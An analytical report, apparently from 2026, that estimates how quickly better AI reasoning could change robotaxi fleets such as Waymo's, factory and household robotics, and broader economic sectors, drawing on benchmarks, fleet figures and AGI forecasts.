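If Waymo had a much better model tomorrow, the DMV would still want proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and that proof would take a long time to gather because errors are rare. Waymo's fleet drives about 6 million miles a week, or roughly 34 million between 1 October and 9 November. If a quarter of those miles were on freeways, the 11 incidents amount to one per 780,000 freeway miles. To show with 95% confidence that a new system is ten times better, Waymo would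 need about 23 million freeway miles without an incident. That would take the whole fleet nearly four months at that share of freeway driving, and the fleet isn't allowed on California's freeways. Staged construction zones and simulations can provide evidence much sooner, but only if the regulator accepts that they resemble real driving conditions.

A better reasoner would probably have prevented the traffic-break incident and some of the others, but it would shorten the restriction only to the extent that it also made the proof easier.

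### From 4,488 vehicles to 100,000

A robotaxi can serve only one trip at a time, so a large service needs a large fleet however clever the software is. If a fleet of $N_0$ vehicles grows at a yearly rate $g$, it reaches $N$ vehicles after

$$t=\frac{\ln(N/N_0)}{\ln(1+g)}\text{ years}.$$

Waymo's fleet would grow from 4,488 vehicles to 100,000 in 4.5 years, by mid-2031, if it doubled every year. At 50% annual growth, this would take 7.7 years, until mid-2034.

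Recent growth is closer to the slower rate. The recalls covered 3,871 vehicles in the summer and 4,488 in November, a growth rate of roughly 35 to 45% a year. The true rate may be lower, because the earlier recall left out cars that couldn't drive on freeways by themselves.

Waymo plans to expand its fleet much faster. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that the company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Collins (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, gives an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026. To meet the interim goal, Waymo would have to add about 585 vehicles a week after the November recall, almost as many as it had added since the summer. Cars it owns but hasn't yet put into driverless service could close part of the gap. If Waymo has 20,000 vehicles at the end of 2027 and then doubles its fleet every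 year, it will reach 100,000 in the spring of 2030.

Waymo could probably fund the expansion. At an illustrative $150,000 each, the 15,500 extra vehicles would cost $2.3 billion, and Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October. Regulatory permission takes longer to get. The DMV approved a larger area of California, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo also needed approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. It applied on 28 January and got approval on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's (CPUC, 2026). When the DMV gave its approval, Waymo expected to welcome riders in San Diego in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

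Demand may also be a limit. Waymo's extra miles in California in the third quarter did not produce extra rides, as they would have if a shortage of cars had been holding it back. Opening new areas and returning to the freeways may therefore matter more in the short run than buying cars.

Even 100,000 vehicles would serve a modest share of the market. At 20 rides a day each, about Waymo's current rate, they would provide 2 million rides a day. Uber handled about 38 million trips a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, including deliveries.

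### Tesla, Chinese operators and driverless trucks

Other operators publish less than Waymo has to in California, and some of the best comparable figures date from late 2025.

| | Scale | Human help | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Over 500,000 paid rides a week (November 2026) | About 4 remote stops per 100 rides in California | Paid routine service |
| Baidu's Apollo Go, China | 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 | Remote staff | Paid routine service |
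| Tesla, Austin | Small fleet (early 2026) | An employee in most cars | Pilot |
| Aurora's trucks, Texas | 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025 | An observer in the cab, who does not drive | Early commercial service, close to a pilot |

Baidu's service was then about as large as Waymo's in California, which gave roughly 2.7 million rides in the same quarter. Baidu's rides had tripled in a year, and its purpose-built car costs less than $30,000. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, finished 2025 with more than 1,000 vehicles and planned to have 3,000 by the end of 2026. This growth came before the 2026 gain in reasoning, so it is more likely due to cheaper vehicles and permission from city governments than to better general reasoning.

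Tesla is the operator most plausibly limited by software. It launched its robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat and began to offer some rides without one in January 2026. Millions of people already own Teslas. If a better model made those cars safe without a driver, the company could in principle turn many of them into robotaxis with a software update, although older ones may lack a powerful enough computer. Tesla would still need permission in each place, and the California State Assembly described Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state.

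Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage than Waymo's fleet, which now drives 100,000 miles in about three hours. Trucks spend most of their time on freeways, where Waymo has had its worst problems. However, a truck that runs between two depots meets fewer kinds of road, and its operator can check the route for closures every morning. The economic case is good because a driverless truck needs no rest breaks and can run almost around the clock. But California didn't allow even testing of heavy driverless trucks until 2026. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that unions had repeatedly supported bills to restrict them. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that the DMV has now approved testing, and Aurora welcomed the decision.

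### Has growth changed since the reasoning gain?

Growth in Waymo's rides has slowed so far, not accelerated. Weekly rides doubled between April 2025 and March 2026. At that pace they would have reached about 810,000 by mid-November 2026, well above the upper end of FutureSearch's estimate, which is 700,000. The freeway restriction will probably slow growth further this winter.

This isn't yet evidence against the claim, because GPT-6 Astra came out in September and Waymo would need time to turn a similar gain into a driving system and test it. September's record month doesn't support the claim either, since freeway rides had just returned and the summer had been weak.

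If better reasoning speeds up the sector, the rate at which cars need human help should fall before the number of rides increases. Remote assistance stops stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in two successive quarters. A forecaster could assign a probability that Waymo's California filing for the third quarter of 2027 will report fewer than 2.5 stops per 1,000 miles. That forecast doesn't depend on how many cars Waymo buys or which cities allow it to operate. However, Waymo could lower the rate by avoiding difficult roads, so whoever grades the forecast should also check that the cars are driving on freeways again.

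### Exposure, limiting factor and deployment stage

| Use | Exposure | Limiting factor | Deployment stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis on city streets | Low for a general-purpose model, high for a driving system | Permission for new areas, then demand and fleet size | Paid routine service in some cities |
| Taxis on freeways | The same | Proof that cars handle closures and police directions | Back to testing at Waymo, after a year of paid rides |
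| Long-distance trucks | The same, apart from loading and inspections | Proof of safety, and permission | Between pilot and routine service in Texas |
| Privately owned cars without a driver | The same | Software that is safe on almost any road | Demonstration |

Reasoning matters most in the second and fourth rows, where cars encounter rare scenes that no one has prepared them for. Once a better driving system has passed its tests, it can spread quickly through an existing fleet. Waymo updated all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June, whereas at Penda's clinics in Kenya each officer had to decide whether to follow the AI's advice. A software update alone can't bring the cars to a new city, which still requires vehicles, depots and a permit.

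## Robotics

A factory owner can test a new robot in a fenced-off corner of the building without the permits a taxi operator needs. Robotics is therefore the most direct test of the common claim that a model that reasons much better than another will also control a robot better. Until recently the claim seemed false, but results since September 2026 have complicated that conclusion.

### From planning to movement

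A robot policy is a trained program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Most robots at work today don't have one. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most do narrow, repetitive tasks by following a fixed program or a human operator's remote commands. Epoch AI gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The arm can't adjust, so engineers have to make sure every frame arrives in the same position.

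Language models were first used in robotics as planners. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a Google system from 2022 that could break cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. Separate software had to carry out each step. Google's PaLM-E, from March 2023, could also interpret images, but according to Understanding AI it still produced only commands in words, such as "move the blue block to the left".

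Later that year Google built RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, which could output the movements itself. Most of today's robot start-ups use the same basic method:

1. Developers take a language model that can already interpret images.
2. They collect demonstrations. Typically, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movements.
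3. They train the model further on these recordings until it can output the next movement as a short list of numbers, such as the position and rotation of the gripper.
4. The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and sends it to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

Google used 130,000 demonstrations to train RT-2. If each took one minute, recording them would take one person more than a year of full-time work. The largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second, too slow for many tasks.

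This history supported the view that robotics was limited by data and hands rather than reasoning. Language models could learn from internet text, but nobody had a comparable collection of recorded movements. Williams reports that producing the movements, which roboticists call the dexterity problem, turned out to be a bigger obstacle than planning. If that is still true, a model that plans better will give a robot better instructions, but the robot still won't be able to carry them out.

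### General-purpose models at the controls

#### July: mostly failure

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of general-purpose models on several robots, most of them simulated. The researchers varied how much help the models got.

| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Move a simulated arm directly through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove | 0 to 5.5% of attempts succeeded |
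| The same, with a cursor that reports which object is at a point and how far away it is | The best model rose from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks |
| Supervise a trained policy that moves the arm | Far better than direct control, but worse than the policy alone on familiar tasks |
| Make a simulated humanoid stand up from the floor | No model succeeded even once |

The models were also 200 to 400 times too slow to keep a legged robot balanced, which takes about 83 commands a second. They produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands, so their results show what the models could do if speed were no obstacle. Speed matters less for an arm bolted to a table, because it can't fall over.

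In the supervision test, the policy proposed each movement and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Claude Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, did worse on familiar tasks than two older Claude models because it overruled the policy too often. But on three new tasks that the policy could not do at all, it was the only model to solve a significant portion. General ability therefore helped most where the policy had no training, and it might similarly help a driverless car with rare scenes.

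Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. On navigation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 whether it did no reasoning, had a fixed reasoning budget or used the maximum setting. Mythos Preview was an exception, rising from 40.2 at a low setting to 54.1 at the maximum. Newer models did better than older ones overall, but Berman and colleagues credit this to improvements in skills such as vision and understanding three-dimensional space. These results are evidence against the narrow claim that more thinking is enough, but they are compatible with the broader claim that models that improve in general also get better with robots.

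In one failure with a real four-legged robot, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a rubbish bin ahead, noted that it was to the left of a marker on the camera image, and concluded that the way was clear. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. The reasoning was coherent but relied on a wrong estimate of the bin's position.

#### September and October: GPT-6 Astra

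OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, the picture was surprisingly good. Williams explains that Astra, unlike earlier general-purpose models, was good at specifying exact positions for the gripper. It briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised robot models. But it paused for seconds before each movement, and Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that "currently it's not very useful".

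In October, the simulation platform RoboColiseum compared four general-purpose models with dedicated robot policies, according to *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) from the Chinese AI news service 机器之心.

| | General-purpose models | Dedicated policies |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall score | 76.28 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 77.54 (Paimon) |
| Following instructions and understanding space | Three of the four beat the best dedicated policy | Behind |
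| General manipulation | 39 to 47 | 63 to 66 |

The overall scores are almost equal, but the last row would matter most to a factory that needs a robot to handle objects. The dedicated policies kept their own training and control software, so the comparison is not perfectly even.

RoboColiseum also examined why the models failed. Astra recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and did better after the researchers told it how to hold the handles, so it had lacked knowledge that could be put into words. With a pair of five-fingered hands, though, Astra never got a stable grip on a bowl, even after the researchers gave it the position and shape of the fingers and palms. The researchers also degraded the images by adding noise, dropping frames and partly blocking the lens. GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions then fell from 95.5 to about 18, while Opus 5.5 still scored about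 76.

A test on a real robot the same month was more encouraging. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a study for the data company Toloka, compared ways of controlling a two-armed robot. On the harder of two object-selection tests, Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts when it used the camera images to choose movements, compared with 30% for conventional control software. But Astra succeeded in only 25% of attempts on the easier test when it had to pick from a menu of ready-made movements using a description in words. The way engineers connect a model to a robot can matter as much as which model they choose.

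#### November: first and second place

After publishing a first test with real robot arms in October, Artificial Analysis tested language models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

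Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart beside a conveyor. Household chores that people do without thinking were harder for the models. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

The widest comparison comes from Playground, a company that combines results from many robot benchmarks into one index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. The index measures the odds that one policy outscores another on the same benchmark. A lead of $d$ points means odds of

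$$10^{d/400},$$

so 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. For two years, the leading policy's odds of beating π0, the best policy of October 2024, doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks, more than four times as fast. That is a clear trend break.

Playground also counted the tasks that policies could complete, which is more useful to a factory than the odds of beating an older policy. In August 2025, the best policy could complete 17% of tasks at least four times out of five on five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. That share rose to 25% in August 2026 and 43% by November 2026.

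### Time and cost per task

A success rate means little to a customer without the time and price, which many demonstrations leave out.

| Test in 2026 | Robot | Success | Time | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboColiseum, October: ten tasks | Simulated | 90% (GPT-6 Astra) | 32.5 minutes on average | – |
| Toropov, October: harder object selection | Real, two arms | 90% (GPT-6 Astra) | – | About $5 per attempt |
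| Playground, November: hardest tasks in one benchmark | Real | 10% (best general-purpose model) | About 30 minutes per completed task | $115 per completed task |

The RoboColiseum time comes from 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, another Chinese report on the same tests. When the researchers removed Astra's feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average time rose to 58 minutes.

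Playground's price per completed task includes the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a completed task costs $c/p$ on average, so a price of $115 at a 10% success rate implies about $11.50 per attempt. If the success rate rose to 90%, a completed task would cost about $12.80, and at 100% it would still cost $11.50. A person who earns $25 an hour and needs two minutes for the same task costs 83 cents.

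Playground projects that if models keep improving at the pace since September, the best model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks within a year, taking about three minutes and $12 per task. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter. The fast projection deserves caution because it extends a trend less than three months old. Both projections assume the gain comes only from fewer failures. Cheaper and faster models would lower the cost per task further, and the price of running models has fallen quickly.

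### Did better reasoning cause the gain?

Until the summer, general progress seemed to have carried over to robots. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.7's robotics gains did not result from a concerted effort to improve in that area. Playground's data suggests the same for most models. Because language models usually control robots by writing code, Playground compared 21 of them on 13 coding tests. The models that were better at coding were usually also better with robots (a rank correlation of 0.81).

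The newest leaders don't fit this pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Taking account of general intelligence scores as well barely changes the gaps. Two successive upgrades show how large the difference is:

| Upgrade | Average coding percentile | Gain in robot rating | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
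| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | 70 points | 1.5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | 317 points | 6.2 times |

Gemini improved far more at coding but far less at controlling robots. According to Playground, some labs have probably started to train their general-purpose models specifically for robots. Public results can't confirm this, and a gain in another skill that coding tests miss, such as spatial vision, could produce the same pattern.

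If Playground is right, reasoning gains only partly carry over to robots, and much of the sudden acceleration came from deliberate training. That would weaken the claim as it is usually stated, because an AGI-level advance would not automatically improve robots. It would still be encouraging for robotics, since a lab that can get such a large gain from extra training can presumably do it again.

### Models built for robots

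In July 2026, Google DeepMind released two models that split the work of running a robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the task, talks to people and tracks progress, while Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model, turns each step into movements. According to Parada, a smaller version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. That is far fewer than the 130,000 demonstrations used for RT-2, although the new model starts with much more prior training. If this holds for difficult tasks, a shortage of data limits robotics less than it used to.

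The results vary enormously by task. These figures are Google DeepMind's own, as given in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms with simple grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sorting varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Picking up and placing objects | 74.2% |
| Humanoid with five-fingered hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
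| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | A task with a zip-lock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | A task with a dustpan | 32% |

The robot succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in, which requires it to line up the thread and feel whether it has caught. Screwing a bulb in takes no more understanding than unscrewing it, so better reasoning would probably do little to close that gap. The simple grippers were also more reliable than the humanoid hands on most tasks, so a factory that can choose its jobs may be better off with grippers.

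On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced the next version, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that in the company's laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30 to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. A rate of 40% would become 52 to 80%. The robots also worked 20 to 30% faster.

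The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. In a proof of concept there, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them and put them into containers, succeeding 96% of the time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that this took only a few weeks of extra training and that performance dropped very little on the real line. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they took or whether the robot kept up with the line.

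### What a factory would need

A 96% success rate is excellent in a laboratory but poor on a production line. If that rate applies to each bracket and the robot handles one a minute, the robot will fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. O'Shei (2026), in *Skill count hides the reliability gap in robotics*, argues that manufacturers care little about how many skills a robot has. They need one station to run for thousands of cycles at a fixed pace without an error that somebody has to fix.

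The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. For an even chance of getting through 1,000 brackets without a failure, the robot needs

$$p=0.5^{1/1000}\approx 99.93\%,$$

which means one failure in about 1,440. That is nearly 60 times fewer failures than at 96%.

But a factory may not need such a perfect run if the robot notices its mistakes. Suppose it picks up half of the dropped brackets itself, and a worker spends two minutes on each of the others. A robot that drops 2.4 an hour then needs 2.4 minutes of help an hour, so one worker could in principle look after about 25 robots. The line must keep running in the meantime, which a small stock of filled containers would allow. Better reasoning should also improve a robot's ability to recognise that something has gone wrong and decide what to do about it. The amount of human help a robot needs per hour is therefore a better measure of progress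 here than its success rate.

To react quickly, robots will probably need a large model for reasoning and a smaller, faster one for movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton whom Williams interviewed, doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it is slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is much too large to run on a robot. A robot would need a small local model in any case, to keep it safe if the connection fails. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, however, thinks that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

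General-purpose models can help even if they never control a robot. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulations and produce training data. The Decoder describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model in simulation by rewarding code that made a robot move correctly. Its success at stacking cubes in simulation rose from 4% to 44%, and it reached 76% on a real arm. A small model like this is far cheaper to run than Astra. However, simulators still imitate friction, soft materials and contact badly, so a skill that works in simulation can fail on a real object. Building a better simulator takes programming and physics, which general-purpose models are good at.

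### Robots on sale and robots at work

Humanoids are already fairly cheap. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, lists its G1 at $13,500, and the American company 1X sells its household robot NEO for $20,000. Production is growing from a low level:

| Company | Output or capacity | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | More than 5,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 | – |
| Figure and 1X | Factories for about 10,000 robots a year | 100,000 a year within a few years |
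| Tesla | Missed its promise of 10,000 robots for 2025 | A car line converted to make a million a year |

Shipments are a poor measure of use, because a robot that a university buys for research counts as much as one that fills containers all day. Unitree's G1 is popular enough with researchers that Anthropic and Artificial Analysis both used a simulated copy of it. Production use is a much stricter test. On Epoch AI's scale, a robot reaches that stage only when it has proven its economic value and meets its industry's safety and quality standards. A proof of concept, such as the one at Mercedes-Benz, does not qualify regardless of its success rate.

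Manufacturing would limit the speed of change even if the software were perfect. Suppose the industry makes 20,000 useful humanoids in 2027 and doubles its output every year. By the end of 2031 it will have made 620,000. The United States alone has more than 12 million manufacturing workers, so people would still do most of the work. But robots are much smaller than cars, and making a few million a year would take only a fraction of the car industry's capacity. Once robots are worth their price, their supply could grow faster than Waymo's fleet, because customers can put them to work without waiting for a service to launch in their city.

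Ordinary industrial arms may change sooner. Millions are already installed, and the arm often costs less than the engineering needed to design the workstation and program every movement. If an arm costs $20,000, roughly the average price, and the engineering costs three times as much, the total is $80,000. AI that halved the engineering cost would save $30,000, more than the price of the arm. Much of this engineering is programming and planning on a computer, where general-purpose models are strongest, so better reasoning could make robots worthwhile for shorter production runs without any gain in dexterity.

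### Could AGI design the robots it needs?

If physical and intellectual work complement each other, as in the saturation model, a shortage of capable robots will limit what an AGI can achieve. Optimists reply that an AGI would soon know which robots to build. Their argument has four steps:

1. People already operate drones, cranes and surgical robots from a distance. An AI that can do any remote job could learn to operate such machines too.

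2. Existing bodies can do more than their software allows. With a person in a virtual-reality headset in control, NEO has loaded a dishwasher and folded laundry, slowly and clumsily. If a person can do a task through the robot, the body is good enough.

3. Few jobs need a human hand. People with simple split-hook prostheses farm and weld. A machine can also have its tool bolted on, and engineers can redesign products with parts that slot together easily.

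4. The AI could report exactly where each robot fails and help design the next one while factories are still expanding production.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the best-known sceptic, argues that human dexterity depends on touch, for which the skin of a hand has about 17,000 sensors, and that today's humanoids won't become dexterous because their developers hardly try to record touch. If he is right, more video and better reasoning won't be enough, because somebody first has to build hands that can sense touch and then collect data with them.

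Remote control can show who is right about a given task. If a skilled operator can do the task through the robot and the AI can't, the software is the limit. If the operator also fails, the robot needs a better body or sensors. The laundry failures in Artificial Analysis' test look like a software problem by this standard, although NEO is a different robot. Astra's failure to hold a bowl is harder to classify, because nobody reported whether a remote operator could have held it with the same robot hands.

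The optimists' case is strong for factories, where engineers control the surroundings and can remove the hardest steps. It is weaker for repairs in old buildings, where an electrician may have to reach behind a cabinet and reconnect a cable by feel, in a space not designed for machines. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga estimate that jobs that involve handling objects in changing surroundings account for 19.5% of US working time. There is also little public evidence about forceful work or durability, and a robot that can fold a shirt for a video may still break down after a month of lifting boxes.

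Even if all four steps are right, building and testing the hardware would still take time. An AGI could design a better robot hand in a day, but engineers would have to build it, wear it out and fix what broke, probably several times. Optimists expect this work to happen during the years it takes to build enough robots anyway, so it might add little to the total time. That seems plausible for grippers and wheeled robots, which companies already make in large numbers, but much less certain for hands with a sense of touch.

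### Exposure, limiting factor and deployment stage

| Use | Exposure | Limiting factor | Deployment stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms that repeat one movement | High for the engineering, low for the movement | Cost of setting up each new task | Change visible across the sector, long before general-purpose models |
| Arms and humanoids that sort or pack varied parts | Low for reasoning alone, high for a robot with a good policy | Reliability and speed, then the number of robots | Pilot |
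| General-purpose models that control robots directly | The same | Speed, cost and handling of objects | Demonstration |
| Housework and repairs | The same | Dexterity, touch and unpredictable surroundings | Mostly demonstration, often with a remote operator |

A warehouse picker's exposure is only 2.5% if AI means a general-purpose model that gives advice. That figure would rise sharply if the same model could also run the robot, which seemed remote in July but is now reasonable to forecast. A useful forecast for the second row would specify the hours worked: by the end of 2028, a humanoid or two-armed robot with a trained policy works 1,000 hours on one production line, with a person stepping in less than once an hour, and the factory pays for it.

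## Putting dates on the ranking

A ranking of sectors gives the order in which they would change, but not the dates. Software can change before hospitals whether hospitals follow in three years or in thirty. A forecast that a robot will work 1,000 hours on one production line by the end of 2028 therefore needs a separate reason for the date. Forecasters usually start with base rates, meaning how long comparable changes took in the past, and then adjust for what is different this time.

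### How long earlier technologies took

The standard example is electricity in American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts gained little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. The new layouts required new buildings and new habits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, puts the lag between the first use of electricity and productivity gains across manufacturing at two to four decades.

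They contrast this with ChatGPT. The table's figure for self-driving cars comes from *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

| Technology | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in US factories | First use | Productivity gains across the sector | 20–40 years |
| Self-driving cars | Early development | Reliable systems | More than 20 years |
| ChatGPT | Launch | 100 million users | 2 months |

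The times differ partly because they have different end points. The last row measures how long it took people to try a program, while the first measures how long it took a whole sector to produce more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer. At least 700 million were using leading systems every week, although the share of users probably remained below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But a forecaster who wants to know when hospital costs will fall needs a base rate for the time until costs or output change, and those times are much longer.

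### The productivity J-curve

Measured output per worker can even fall before it rises as a technology spreads. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Suppose a warehouse takes 10 of its 100 workers off parcels for two years to redesign the work around new robots. If the other 90 each handle as many parcels as before, output per worker falls by 10%. The 10 are producing something valuable, but statisticians don't count better procedures as output. Once the new system works, output per worker might rise to 30% above its old level.

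A lack of visible gains after two years is therefore weak evidence that a technology has failed. But people could use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing figure, so anyone who relies on it should show that companies are reorganising, for example by counting the staff hours spent on it. Sarma and colleagues think the absence of economy-wide effects from AI so far fits both the early part of a J-curve and slow adoption.

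### Do the old lags still apply?

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of three central disagreements in AGI forecasting. The best-known case for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect transformative effects to take decades. Tawil explains that Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from reliability, by which they mean behaving consistently, coping with small disturbances and failing in predictable ways. In their tests, reliability improved only modestly over nearly two years of rapid gains in capability.

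In safety-critical work especially, developers discover many rare failures only through testing and limited use. They then have to test each fix, so progress depends on how quickly they gain experience. A model that is right 99% of the time may still need someone to check all of its work. Companies then have to connect old record systems, settle who is liable and retrain staff, and a more capable model helps little with those tasks.

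People who expect rapid diffusion reply that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, might adapt to a company's procedures and solve its own deployment problems. Aschenbrenner expects this of his drop-in worker. Competition between companies and between countries would add to the pressure to use AI.

Arguments that AI will spread slowly because of what models can't do have weakened. In April 2026, Tawil cited a best score of 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index, but Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. Arguments based on the need for proof have held up better, since Waymo would still need months of freeway driving to show that a new system was safer. Past delays in adopting technology are most likely to recur where their causes are still present. In factories, the delay came from having to replace buildings. A haulier that wants driverless trucks still has to buy them, while a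 company can add a chatbot to its website without replacing anything comparable.

### Forecasts of AGI

Company leaders give early dates. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. According to Digg, Shane Legg, his co-founder at Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% in November, and provisionally estimated it at 65%.

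The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates for its more demanding definition. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, with the experts giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The experts put the chance that it arrives this century at 80%, so their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly $0.8\times0.5=40\%$.

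Forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Estimates that shift by decades in a year, or when the question is reworded, are too unstable for a hospital to base its budget on.

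A sector forecast usually doesn't need to predict when AGI will arrive. A trucking company needs to know when a truck will drive safely without anyone in the cab, and that could happen well before or well after a panel agrees that AGI exists.

### Almost everyone expected too little of AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

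| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
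| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The last row matters most for sector forecasts. The people who badly underestimated the models were still right that most of the economy would carry on as usual.

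One-year forecasts of AI capability can be quite good, but errors over several years can be very large. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low.

### What forecasters expect of particular sectors

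The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel about health, drugs and driverless taxis. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the health forecasts, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the range of answers on drugs. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* covers the taxis in an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research. The robot forecast comes from Bank of America, as reported by Fortune (2026).

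| Question | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 | 0.27% (end of 2024) | 7.3% (median expert), 2.2% (Mayland) |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040 | 0% | 50% (top quartile of experts), 10% (bottom quartile) |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 0.5 million if AI progress is rapid, 1.65 million if slow |
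| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 95 years if AI progress is rapid, 85 if slow |
| Humanoid robots shipped in 2030 | 90,000 (forecast for 2026) | 1.2 million |

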